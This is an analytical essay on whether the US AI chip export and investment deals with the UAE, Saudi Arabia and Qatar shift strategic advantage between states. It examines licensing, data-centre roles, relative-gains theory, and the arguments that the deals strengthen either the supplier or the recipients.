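# Whether AI Compute Exports and Investment Deals Shift Strategic Advantage Between States

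## What the deals are and what a shift in advantage would mean

AI chips are processors built for artificial intelligence work, and the best of them come from a handful of companies, most of them American. Since May 2025 the United States government has agreed to let buyers in other countries acquire far more of these chips than earlier rules allowed, often alongside promises to invest in American AI. The largest deals are with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Both sides expect to profit. Whether the deals also make one state stronger compared with another depends partly on who owns and runs the chips, how many have arrived, and which two states one compares.

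### Why states want AI chips

Compute, the processing power that chips supply, is used to train AI models and to run them. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, describes training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, or "weights", until the outputs improve. Training the most capable models requires large clusters of advanced chips working together, and leading developers have increased the computing power used for their largest models by many orders of magnitude over a decade. Once a model is trained, every answer and every step of an automated task takes chip time, so the stock of chips limits how many people, companies and agencies can use AI at once.

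The bureau argues for controlling chips because the models built with them could support military planning and intelligence work, strengthen cyberattacks, and make weapons of mass destruction easier to build. It also expects the models to bring large economic benefits. But the link from chips to national power is indirect. A state with a full data centre still needs engineers, data and a good model, and states can rent computing power over a network without having a data centre.

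Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is based in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of its advanced chips. American export controls still apply to these chips because they cover certain goods that foreign factories produce with American technology, software or tools. A seller may need an American export licence to ship a chip from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi. Huawei and other Chinese firms make competing chips, but Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States can currently provide high-end chips at scale, because export controls on chipmaking tools limit the volume and quality of Chinese production.

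### Four roles in one data centre

"Chips in the UAE" can describe very different arrangements. The bureau's 2025 rule pointed out that separate parties may own a data centre, guard it, own the computing equipment, secure the software and use the machines. For questions of power between states, four roles matter most:

- The host provides the land, the building and the electricity.
- The owner holds title to the chips.
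- The operator runs the machines and controls access to them.
- The user trains or runs models on them.

One company can fill all four roles, or four companies from different countries can fill one each. A host can cut the power and an operator can lock an account, so the division of roles determines what each party can do in a dispute.

*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares the main Gulf projects along similar lines. Under a partnership that began in 2024, Microsoft runs and controls its Azure cloud inside data centres owned by G42, the UAE's leading AI company, which the government effectively controls. Amazon would also run the cloud in its planned "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia, using its own servers, and Humain, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, would build Saudi models on them. In Humain's separate project with Nvidia, Nvidia sells the chips and Humain is to own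 and operate the whole installation. Chavez considered the Nvidia project the one with the greatest host-nation autonomy and a higher risk that Saudi and American aims would diverge, differences that a count of chips per country would not show.

### The terms of May 2025

During his Gulf visit in May 2025, President Trump joined the Emirati president in Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of a planned AI campus that could draw 5 gigawatts of electricity. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), work began on a first data centre of 1 gigawatt, and G42 would lead a consortium with American partners. The consortium for this first phase, called Stargate UAE, includes OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. G42 provides the money and the site, and American firms are to supply and operate most of the AI systems.

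The other headline term was a preliminary agreement, reported by Lawfare, that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42, an Emirati company, would get 20 percent, or 100,000 chips a year, and the rest would go to American companies with data centres in the country, such as Microsoft and Oracle. Chavez described the 500,000 as an upper limit and noted that the duration and final quantity were uncertain. He expected the licences to exclude Chinese technology and personnel, and to give American officials logs and inspection rights.

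If each of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, the 5-gigawatt campus could power some 2.5 million of them, or five years of imports at the full rate. Chavez's account puts around 100,000 chips in the first gigawatt, but that figure is doubtful because, at two kilowatts each, they would need only about a fifth of that power.

Saudi Arabia's firm commitments were smaller than the UAE's, but its ambitions were as large. Humain and Nvidia agreed on a first delivery of 18,000 GB300 chips for a planned 500-megawatt cluster, with hundreds of thousands more over five years. Amazon and Humain announced a joint investment of over $5 billion in the AI Zone. Humain also set a goal of processing 7 percent of the world's AI workloads by 2030, with 6.6 gigawatts of capacity. A government-to-government framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, covered the UAE's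 projects. Chavez found no public equivalent for Saudi Arabia, so oversight there rested on ordinary export controls and the companies' own compliance systems. Both governments also pledged to invest in the United States, which was a large part of what Washington hoped to get from the deals.

Other recipients include Malaysia, where American officials worry about chips moving on to China, and Kenya, where Microsoft and G42 have invested together. France is a different kind of recipient because its Bleu project offers Microsoft's cloud under French rules on jurisdiction and access to data. Bleu is an example of sovereign AI, the term governments use for efforts to keep AI infrastructure, models or data under national control.

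### What was licensed and what was built

The Gulf deals were announced well before the chip exports were authorised. When Chavez wrote in October 2025, nobody had disclosed an export licence for any of that year's Gulf projects. The following month, the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. That was about a third of G42's annual share under the preliminary agreement. It was nearly double Humain's first order, but a small part of the hundreds of thousands of chips Humain wanted.

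Construction has gone more slowly than the announced figures might suggest. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the first two buildings were complete, with a combined capacity of 200 megawatts. That is a fifth of the capacity planned for the first phase and 4 percent of that planned for the whole campus. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) adds that Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds its data centres, has begun commissioning at the site, the stage when engineers test power and cooling. Two hundred megawatts could run roughly 100,000 GB300 chips, but the completion of the buildings does not show that the chips are installed and working.

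Some Emirati capacity is outside the campus. Khazna is about to hand over a 100-megawatt centre in the emirate of Ajman, and CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reported a further deployment in August. The campus may never take the form the two presidents unveiled. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, hardened ones, after Iran named the original site as a target.

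On the Saudi side, the 18,000 chips in the first order are planned and the 35,000 in the licence are permitted, but neither figure counts chips in operation. Any claim that the deals have already changed the balance of power therefore rests on a small fraction of the announced computing power, and claims about the full programme are forecasts.

### The American rules

US export rules changed repeatedly while the companies were building. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the Diffusion Rule), which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and eighteen partners had almost unrestricted access to chips, arms-embargoed countries such as China had almost none, and everyone else, including the Gulf states, had quotas. Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)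 announced that it would rescind the rule, would not enforce it in the meantime and would issue a replacement later, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Older licence requirements still covered the Gulf, so officials decided on exports there case by case. In July 2026 the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lifted the requirement for the Emirati government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies. In November 2026 the bureau tightened the rules for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand by requiring licences for advanced chips, citing the risk of diversion, meaning illegal onward shipment to forbidden buyers.

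The "rescission" of May 2025 was thus a decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Pillsbury notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General that November to determine whether the press release counted as a rule. Most of the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for another year. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates its formal removal to the November 2026 rule.

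The Diffusion Rule never took practical effect, but its limits are a useful benchmark for how much computing power American officials then thought safe to send abroad. Through ordinary licences, a country in the middle tier could receive chips with a total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022, scores about 15,800, so the quota came to roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same performance). A company that passed a security review could exceed that quota, up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents per country by 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security set that higher limit to stay about twelve months behind the cluster size that the most advanced models would need.

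The preliminary UAE agreement would have exceeded both limits. Conservatively counting each new chip as two H100s, G42's share alone is 200,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is four times the ordinary three-year quota for the whole country, and it would exceed the ceiling for a reviewed company during the second year. The rule also limited American companies, which under its broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 percent in any single middle-tier country. The Biden administration therefore treated the location of chips as a security matter even when the owner was American. The 2025 deals put much more weight on who owns and operates the chips.

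### Advantage over whom?

A state has strategic advantage over another to the extent that it can pursue its aims against the other's resistance, whether by force, by economic pressure or by controlling something the other cannot easily replace. Because advantage is always over a particular state, a deal cannot raise a state's strategic advantage in general.

A state makes an absolute gain when it becomes better off than before, and a relative gain when it becomes better off compared with another state. Suppose a single number could express each state's AI capability. The supplier starts at 100, its rival at 40, and the recipient and its neighbour at 4 each. A chip deal then adds 4 to the supplier's score, through revenue and access to energy, and 6 to the recipient's.

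| Comparison | Before | After | Who gains ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier against recipient | 100 to 4 | 104 to 10 | Recipient |
| Supplier against rival | 100 to 40 | 104 to 40 | Supplier |
| Recipient against neighbour | 4 to 4 | 10 to 4 | Recipient |

These numbers can support both the claim that the deal strengthens the supplier and the claim that it strengthens the recipient. The size of the shift also depends on whether the supplier's lead over the recipient is measured as a difference or a ratio. The difference barely changes, from 96 to 94, while the ratio falls from 25 to about 10.

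In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco gave the classic argument for why a state should care if its partner gains more from a deal. No higher authority protects states from one another, so a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. Grieco wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is the partner's payoff and k is its sensitivity to the gap. In the example, V is 4 and W is 6. With k at 1, the supplier values the deal at 2 and accepts. With k at 3, the value falls to −2 and the supplier refuses, even though the deal would have made it richer. Grieco expected k to be low between close allies and high between adversaries. The United States designated the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, which suggests that its k toward the UAE is fairly low, though well above its k toward Britain or Japan.

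Robert Powell objected that including k assumes a concern about relative gains instead of explaining it. In his 1991 model, states care only about their own welfare, and they worry about relative gains when the losses from fighting would be low enough that one side could later use its larger gain to attack the other. If those losses would be too high, unequal deals can go ahead. An Emirati attack on the United States is not a serious prospect, so Powell's model implies that the gap in gains between supplier and recipient should hardly worry Washington in itself. Washington would need another reason to worry, such as the risk that chips or access to them could pass to China, which could use them against American interests.

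Duncan Snidal, also writing in 1991, showed that the number of states changes the result. With only two, one side's relative gain is the other's relative loss. With several, two states that trade can both pull ahead of those left out, and a state that refuses to trade may fall behind. If the supplier in the example declines and the rival makes the sale instead, gaining 4, the supplier's lead over the rival shrinks from 60 to 56 instead of growing to 64. The common argument that America must sell before China does follows this logic, and it depends on the assumption that China could make the sale. Snidal also accepted that relative gains matter most in a contest between two dominant powers, and many officials in Washington see their relationship with Beijing in roughly those terms.

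Arguments about the Gulf deals often switch between these comparisons. Lawfare recommends using the deals to draw the Gulf away from Chinese technology and steer Gulf capital towards American priorities. Chavez warns that Gulf money could "potentially invert leverage" by making American companies dependent on their funders. Both could be correct, since the first concerns the supplier's position against its rival and the second its position against the recipient.

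The comparison between the recipient and its neighbours gets the least attention in Washington, but it probably matters a good deal in the Gulf. Chavez thought Saudi Arabia could eventually overtake the UAE in total computing power if Humain met its targets. An early lead over Saudi Arabia may be worth having for the UAE even if all the chips come from a supplier that could stop selling.

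## The case that exports strengthen the supplier

The Trump administration argues that selling AI chips to friendly countries strengthens the United States against China. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who helped lead the Gulf negotiations, made this case to Fox Business a week after the president's 2025 trip to the region (*Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*). He said that if America turned the Gulf states away, they would buy from China and the result would be "a Huawei Belt and Road", a reference to Beijing's programme of building infrastructure abroad. He wanted Gulf money to be "the piggy bank for US AI" instead.

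Two months later the White House made this general policy. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for exporting the full American "stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It described failing to meet foreign demand as an "unforced error" that would drive these countries to America's rivals. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had advocated much the same goal, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Trump announces AI Action Plan for the United States*. Lawfare and Chavez also favour the deals, but only if Washington attaches conditions and enforces them.

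Supporters make five arguments, about adoption, revenue, capacity, exclusion and concessions. Each depends on different facts, so one can fail while the others stand.

### Adoption

The argument is that countries that start by building their AI on American chips, software and cloud services will find it expensive to switch later. If that expense keeps them as customers, American companies will go on setting the technical standards and Washington will keep some influence over how the systems develop. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said in July 2025 that he wanted America to be "the ecosystem of choice globally", a remark quoted by Georgetown University's CSET. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticised the policy but also described the export packages as making partners dependent on American technology.

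The best-known obstacle to switching away from Nvidia is CUDA, the platform it released in 2007 for programming its chips. Most AI developers write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls on Nvidia's libraries to do the arithmetic and pass data between chips. Those libraries are built for Nvidia hardware, so rivals have to supply their own, as AMD does with ROCm and Huawei does with CANN. A standard model can often run on a rival's chips after modest changes, but it may run slowly until engineers rewrite and tune the custom parts. Large training runs are the hardest to move because thousands of chips have to work in step, while a finished model that only answers queries is much easier to move.

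Staff experience and contracts also make it harder to switch suppliers. Engineers who have spent years with one system know how it fails and how to fix it. Cloud customers often commit to several years of spending in return for a discount, and they connect their applications to the provider's databases and security tools. To leave, they must copy their data, rebuild those connections and pay for two systems during the changeover.

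Lock-in outlasts the first set of chips only if the cost of moving software and retraining staff exceeds a rival's advantage in price or quality. Suppose a state company pays $1 billion for a cluster that lasts five years. A rival then offers an equally good cluster for $800 million, and moving the software and retraining the staff would cost $150 million. After two years the company stays with its supplier, because leaving would waste the remaining three years, or $600 million, of computing it has already paid for. In the fifth year it has to buy new chips anyway, and switching saves it $50 million. If moving and retraining cost $300 million instead, it would stay even then.

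A customer can also leave Nvidia and still depend on American suppliers. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. These companies have unusually strong engineers, but they show that a customer can work without CUDA. Their alternatives also came from American companies, so if a Gulf company followed them, Nvidia would lose a sale but Washington's position would not weaken.

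### Huawei's networks as a test

Huawei's telecoms equipment is a precedent. Early 5G networks ran on top of existing 4G networks, and equipment from different makers often worked together poorly. An operator with Huawei's 4G equipment therefore had a strong reason to buy its 5G equipment.

Some governments made their telecom operators drop Chinese suppliers despite the cost of switching. Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers expected that decision, together with earlier restrictions, to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. In the United States, replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, mostly in small rural networks, cost about $5 billion, more than twice what Congress had first set aside. Switching costs slowed the removals but did not prevent them once officials had decided that the suppliers were a security threat and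 that Ericsson and Nokia could replace them.

The UAE, by contrast, resisted American pressure to remove Huawei during talks on a $23 billion arms package that included F-35 fighter jets. It suspended the talks in December 2021, and its operators kept working with Huawei. The UAE had other objections, including American restrictions on how it could use the aircraft, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of lock-in. But it is decent evidence that installed equipment can stay in place despite heavy pressure from another great power, which is what the adoption argument implies for American chips.

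AI chips tie customers to a supplier less tightly than telecoms equipment does, for two reasons. New chips outclass old ones within about five years, so customers decide more often whether to stay. Buyers have also watched the Huawei affair and are wary of dependence from the start. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that foreign governments worry about "kill switches" in American technology. Many see open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, as the most practical way to avoid depending on one vendor. CNAS also reports that in February 2026 delegates from over 100 countries endorsed AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. Few could achieve that soon, but the endorsement suggests some would pay a premium to be less dependent.

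The adoption argument holds only if the costs of leaving exceed both a rival's advantage and that premium each time the chips are due for replacement. The Gulf installations are too new to show whether they do. In March 2026 Sacks was already crediting the UAE sales with making American technology a dominant standard, as Combs reported in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (2026), but his claim was about who had won the orders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* left open whether the technology would bind its foreign users to the United States.

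### The American AI Exports Program

The administration's main instrument for spreading the stack is the American AI Exports Program. President Trump ordered its creation in July 2025, in an executive order that the Federal Register published as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). Groups of companies propose packages that cover every layer:

- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
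- data pipelines and labelling systems
- AI models
- security measures
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming

Each proposal must name its target countries and explain who would build, own and operate the data centres. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. The full-stack requirement follows from the adoption argument, since a customer that gets every layer from American companies would have more to replace if it switched suppliers.

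The program has moved slowly. Applications opened in April 2026, and the International Trade Administration (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs it, counted 78 in July. In mid-November the department named the first 33 consortia. By then it was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that the chosen companies get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Each designated consortium still has to find a customer.

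A second phase, which opened to applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for single deals without offering the full stack. This should produce contracts sooner, but it also weakens the lock-in, because a customer that buys only one layer from America can buy the others elsewhere.

The program also might not change anything. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned against using it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. CNAS (2025) had urged the government to fund only strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver. For example, a Salesforce contract with a government that is already a customer would add to the program's totals but do very little for America's position against China.

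The large chip commitments still come from direct agreements between governments. The latest, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), allows up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. QAI, Qatar's national AI company, can receive 100,000 of them, and the rest are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. QAI's share is a third, compared with a fifth for G42 in the preliminary UAE agreement.

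### Revenue

Designing a new generation of chips costs billions of dollars, and training frontier models, the most capable of their time, is also very expensive. Companies reinvest the profit from foreign sales, so the next generation arrives sooner. Semafor wrote that American chipmakers needed another large market because Washington had closed off so much of China, and that Gulf energy and cash would help keep up the pace of innovation in the United States.

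This argument works only if the Gulf orders add to total sales. *America makes AI chip diffusion deal with UAE and KSA*, a critical reply to the deals' defenders, treats the supply of advanced American chips as essentially fixed and argues that the big American technology companies have the money to buy all of them. In that case, a sale to Abu Dhabi replaces a sale to Virginia, and Nvidia earns about the same. Over several years, the Gulf orders could still add to total sales, since firm foreign orders may persuade manufacturers to expand.

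The argument also assumes that a lack of money is holding research back. That is doubtful for Nvidia, whose board authorised another $60 billion of share buybacks in August 2025. It is more plausible for companies that train models, but they do not receive the money from chip sales. Gulf investment in their shares or data centres would help them, though that is separate from chip sales.

### Capacity

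American companies want to run more chips than they can quickly find electricity for at home. CFR blames slow permitting and the limited supply of new electricity to the grid. The Gulf states have energy, capital and accommodating regulators, so data centres there could give American companies computing power that they would otherwise get later or not at all.

Most of the chips planned for the UAE and Qatar would go to American companies, which supports this argument. If those companies own and operate the machines, much of the new capacity serves American firms even though it is abroad.

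This argument holds only if American sites could not have powered the chips in time and the chips' American owners can rely on them when it matters. A company can serve ordinary customers from Abu Dhabi and move the work elsewhere if something goes wrong. It would be more reluctant to put a long training run or sensitive government work there, because the host controls the site and the electricity.

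Semafor compared the Gulf data centres to the Chinese factories that made products cheaply for American companies from the 1990s. Those factories made American technology companies richer, but they also helped China develop the suppliers and skilled workers that its own technology companies now use.

### Exclusion

Sacks told Fox Business that China "would love to make these deals" and that President Trump had made them first. On this argument, every American sale is one that Huawei does not make, so China loses the revenue and the foreign developers who would have improved software for its chips. CFR describes the larger hope that holding the world market will deny China the scale it needs to outcompete the United States. According to ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*, a critical account, Huang and the technology analyst Ben Thompson extend this logic to selling to China itself.

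The argument holds only if China has chips to sell in roughly the quantity and quality that the Gulf wants. *America makes AI chip diffusion deal with UAE and KSA* reports that even SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that defended the deals, doubted that China had them in 2025. The same critique points out that while China is short of chips, every one it exports is one fewer for its own companies. A lost export order would then leave China with more computing power at home, which counts against the claim that losing orders weakens it.

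The case also depends on buyers choosing American products instead of Chinese ones. The UAE has bought American cloud services and Chinese network equipment at the same time, so an American contract does not by itself keep Chinese suppliers out of a market.

### Concessions

If the Gulf states badly want chips that only America can supply, Washington can ask for something in return. The main evidence is G42. According to CFR, Huawei and other Chinese companies were important suppliers to Gulf AI firms, including G42, until the American government made G42 give up its Chinese hardware as a condition of Microsoft's 2024 investment. According to Lawfare, G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which helped secure Microsoft's $1.5 billion.

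The hardware concession looks substantial, since it changed which machines G42 ran. The sale of the stakes looks like a weaker concession. It reduced G42's exposure to China, but Lawfare reports that control of the stakes passed to a new investment vehicle under the UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42.

The bargain did not cover other Gulf ties to Chinese technology companies. Lawfare wrote in 2025 that the Abu Dhabi government's TAMM services platform ran on Tencent's cloud and that Huawei was helping the Saudi government build a data platform. The venture arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had joined a $400 million funding round for Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer. Lawfare proposed making further chip supplies conditional on limits on such investments and on replacing Chinese cloud services in sensitive areas. The published terms of the Qatar deal cover physical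 security, remote access and checks on customers, but do not mention investment in China.

This argument is in tension with the one about exclusion. The Gulf can refuse American demands if China can supply it. If China cannot, Washington can demand a great deal, but a refusal to sell would not give Huawei the market. Supporters can reconcile the two arguments by saying that China has little to offer now but may have much more in a few years, so America should sell while it can still set the terms. CSET's summary of Chavez's report makes roughly this argument, warning that the opportunity may be narrowing as Chinese chips improve.

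That is probably the best version of the supplier's case, but it requires Washington to obtain the concessions early and keep a way to enforce them. Since the July 2026 exemption for G42, American officials can no longer hold up the company's orders by withholding individual licences, so they would need a broader threat to win the next concession.

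## The case that exports strengthen the recipients

Many critics in Washington think the host states will gain the most power from the deals, and Gulf governments are spending heavily in the hope that they will. An Emirati data centre stands on Emirati soil and runs on Emirati electricity, even if an American company owns every chip in it. The critics expect the host to gain influence from the data centre's location and power supply alone, and more if it gets chips of its own.

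### What a host gains without owning the chips

*The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, lists what a government gains from having a data centre on its territory. The government can tax the data centre, inspect it, make the operator work with local partners and require it to keep certain data in the country. It has much less control over a company that serves its citizens from abroad. Tax could become especially important if AI replaces a lot of paid work, because income would then move from wages to company profits. A country where none of those companies operates could lose tax revenue and have nothing to replace it.

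How much a host can collect is less clear. The same researchers modelled the value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. The UAE came first, mainly because projects there start running after about 22 months, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. But its advantage over the United States was only 3.5 percent of the data centre's value, or roughly $350 million over twelve years, before counting the effects of the war with Iran. If the Emirati government demanded more than that in advance, the company would do better to build in Texas.

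A state that provides only the site and the power for a data centre gets a small share of the income, and most of the rest goes to whoever owns the chips. At the Saudi tariff of 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data centre would pay about $3.5 million a month for power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it could sell nearly $200 million of computing in the same time.

Local computing power also matters to armed forces and intelligence services, since a foreign provider could cut them off in a crisis and might see what they are doing. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* (2026) points out that American courts can obtain records held by American cloud companies wherever the servers are, and that a ministry's questions to an AI system reveal what the ministry is preparing for. A local data centre run by Microsoft does not remove that exposure, so a government with secrets to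 keep will want its own chips.

The UAE can now buy AI chips without a US export licence. The July 2026 exemption covers the defence ministry and the armed forces, according to the Federal Register, and has no end date for government agencies. For G42 and Core42, it expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or win a new approval, so Washington has kept more leverage over G42 than over the Emirati armed forces.

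Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect hosts to have a substantial say over AI rules, such as which safety tests a model must pass and which uses are forbidden, though the countries with the leading developers would have the first claim to set them. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes* gives the example of Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform. G42 built it with Microsoft and OpenAI, but the emirate governs how it operates, even if, as Lawfare reported, the platform runs on Tencent's cloud.

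The Gulf states may, however, have to give up some of this authority to attract foreign customers. Both the UAE and Saudi Arabia have proposed "digital embassies", which would keep a foreign government's or company's data under the law of its home country even when the servers are in the Gulf. Just Security discussed a similar idea for placing data under American jurisdiction and found it unclear whether either side would accept it. A host that signed many such agreements would still collect rent but have much less power to regulate.

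### The comparison with OPEC

A host could also threaten to switch the machines off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this leverage to that of OPEC, the group of oil exporters that coordinates its members' output. They argue that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing power could probably do real harm if it credibly threatened to take that power offline.

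The history of oil shows why even a small share of supply can give a state leverage. In the autumn of 1973, Arab producers cut output by about 7 percent of world supply, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. Buyers could neither do without oil nor quickly find more, so they bid against each other for what was left.

The Gulf's plans might reach that share. In *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, Soliman (2026) puts the combined plans of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar at 8 to 10 gigawatts. That would be 8 to 10 percent of the total if AI data centres worldwide draw 100 gigawatts in 2030, roughly the forecast the Carnegie researchers use. But Soliman expects 200 to 300 gigawatts of new capacity within five years, which would reduce the Gulf's share to between 3 and 5 percent. The buildings completed at the Abu Dhabi campus have a capacity of 200 megawatts, at most 0.2 percent of either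 worldwide total.

Computing also differs from oil in ways that weaken the threat. A refinery has to keep buying oil, whereas a company whose data centre shuts down can move the work elsewhere. Soliman therefore argues that losing Gulf data centres would not resemble an oil shock. CSIS adds that no single place controls the supply of computing power, which depends on chips, software, energy and data centres in different countries.

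Finished models are easier to move than training runs. A company can keep copies of a model in several countries and redirect its customers' queries within minutes, but it can resume an interrupted training run elsewhere only if thousands of connected chips are free. Laws that require data to stay in a country can also prevent a move.

In *The Landlord Question*, a study of the Saudi strategy, Marks takes the opposite view from Soliman. He argues that a data centre's tenant is more tightly bound to its landlord than an oil customer is to its supplier, because the tenant's data, model weights and customer relationships are all on the landlord's property. This fairly describes a company that has put everything in one place, but a company that worries about its landlord can keep copies of its data and weights abroad.

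The comparison with oil is strongest for chips, because they can't be copied. If data centres elsewhere are already full, work that leaves the Gulf displaces other work, and the price of computing rises for everyone. The threat is therefore serious only when chips are scarce.

Carrying out the threat would also cost the host more than withholding oil costs an exporter. Oil left in the ground can be sold later, perhaps at a higher price, while an idle chip earns nothing and soon becomes outdated. Based on the Carnegie figures, shutting down a finished 5-gigawatt campus would cost the chips' owners nearly $10 billion a month in lost sales. The host would lose rent and taxes, and probably future investors. It might accept those losses in a grave dispute, but would be unlikely to in a disagreement over a regulation.

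OPEC's power also depends on its members cutting output together. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are building in competition with each other, which weakens both in dealings with technology companies. The Middle East Institute has proposed that the Gulf states build national capacity and then join it into a regional network. Until they do, a shutdown in Abu Dhabi would give Saudi Arabia an opportunity.

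### The offshoring objection

Congressional Democrats attacked the deals within days of the president's 2025 trip. Seven senators and representatives warned in a joint statement that America could come to rely on the Gulf for AI as it relies on Taiwan for advanced chips and once relied on the Middle East for oil (Warner, Coons and colleagues, 2025). Eight Senate Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, wrote in a letter that the agreements would help the two countries rival the United States in AI infrastructure (Senate Democrats, 2025).

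In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued that American ownership would not solve the problem. If one developer cut its costs with cheap Gulf energy and capital, its competitors would feel pressure to follow, and the industry would move abroad one project at a time. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, wrote that the Saudis and Emiratis would gain "immense long-term leverage" if America failed to build enough power at home and its companies came to depend on Gulf energy for training.

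Critics worry more about data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia than they would about data centres in Japan or Britain, because the United States has no mutual defence treaty with either Gulf state. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted that the Emirati air force had trained with China's in Xinjiang, and that Saudi Arabia needed Russia's help to keep oil prices high.

Gulf companies could also become rivals at the frontier themselves. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested some thresholds:

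- Tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would be a manageable risk.
- More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres.
- More than a million by 2027 for a single company could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

They counted each of Nvidia's GB200 chips as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, G42's 100,000 chips a year under the preliminary agreement would come to 500,000 H100-equivalents in two years, over the second threshold. The 35,000 chips that Washington licensed for G42 in November 2025 come to fewer than 90,000 H100-equivalents. The thresholds date from May 2025, and American clusters have grown since, so a Gulf company would now need more chips to catch up. It would also need researchers, who are in short supply in the region.

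There is little sign so far that frontier training is moving to the Gulf. Marks reports that American developers have committed most of their training to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Broadcom through 2027. The training partnerships announced in the Gulf are limited and much smaller than the contracts for running finished models. He attributes this partly to unsettled law. Nobody knows, for example, which country's law would govern a model that an American company trained in Saudi Arabia, or whether Riyadh could block a demand from Washington to disclose it. The objection is therefore a forecast, which is reasonable if those legal questions are settled and electricity stays scarce in America.

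Other critics accept that the deals might be better than nothing but call them second-best, because the United States could build the same data centres at home if it issued permits faster. Running the whole 5-gigawatt campus for a year would take about 44 terawatt-hours, or 1 percent of the electricity that the United States generated in 2023. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway could also supply energy. They would have let American companies build some data centres in the Gulf, but not their largest. They would also have limited Emirati companies to enough chips for models a generation behind the best, a limit that the July 2026 rule does not include.

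Democrats have kept up their opposition. In February 2026, four senators pressed for a resolution condemning the chip sales to the UAE and calling for their reversal (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor*, 2026). Warren (2026) called the July rule part of a "corrupt deal", saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Her charge is about why Washington agreed to the terms, not how much power they transfer.

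### Surveillance and power within the Middle East

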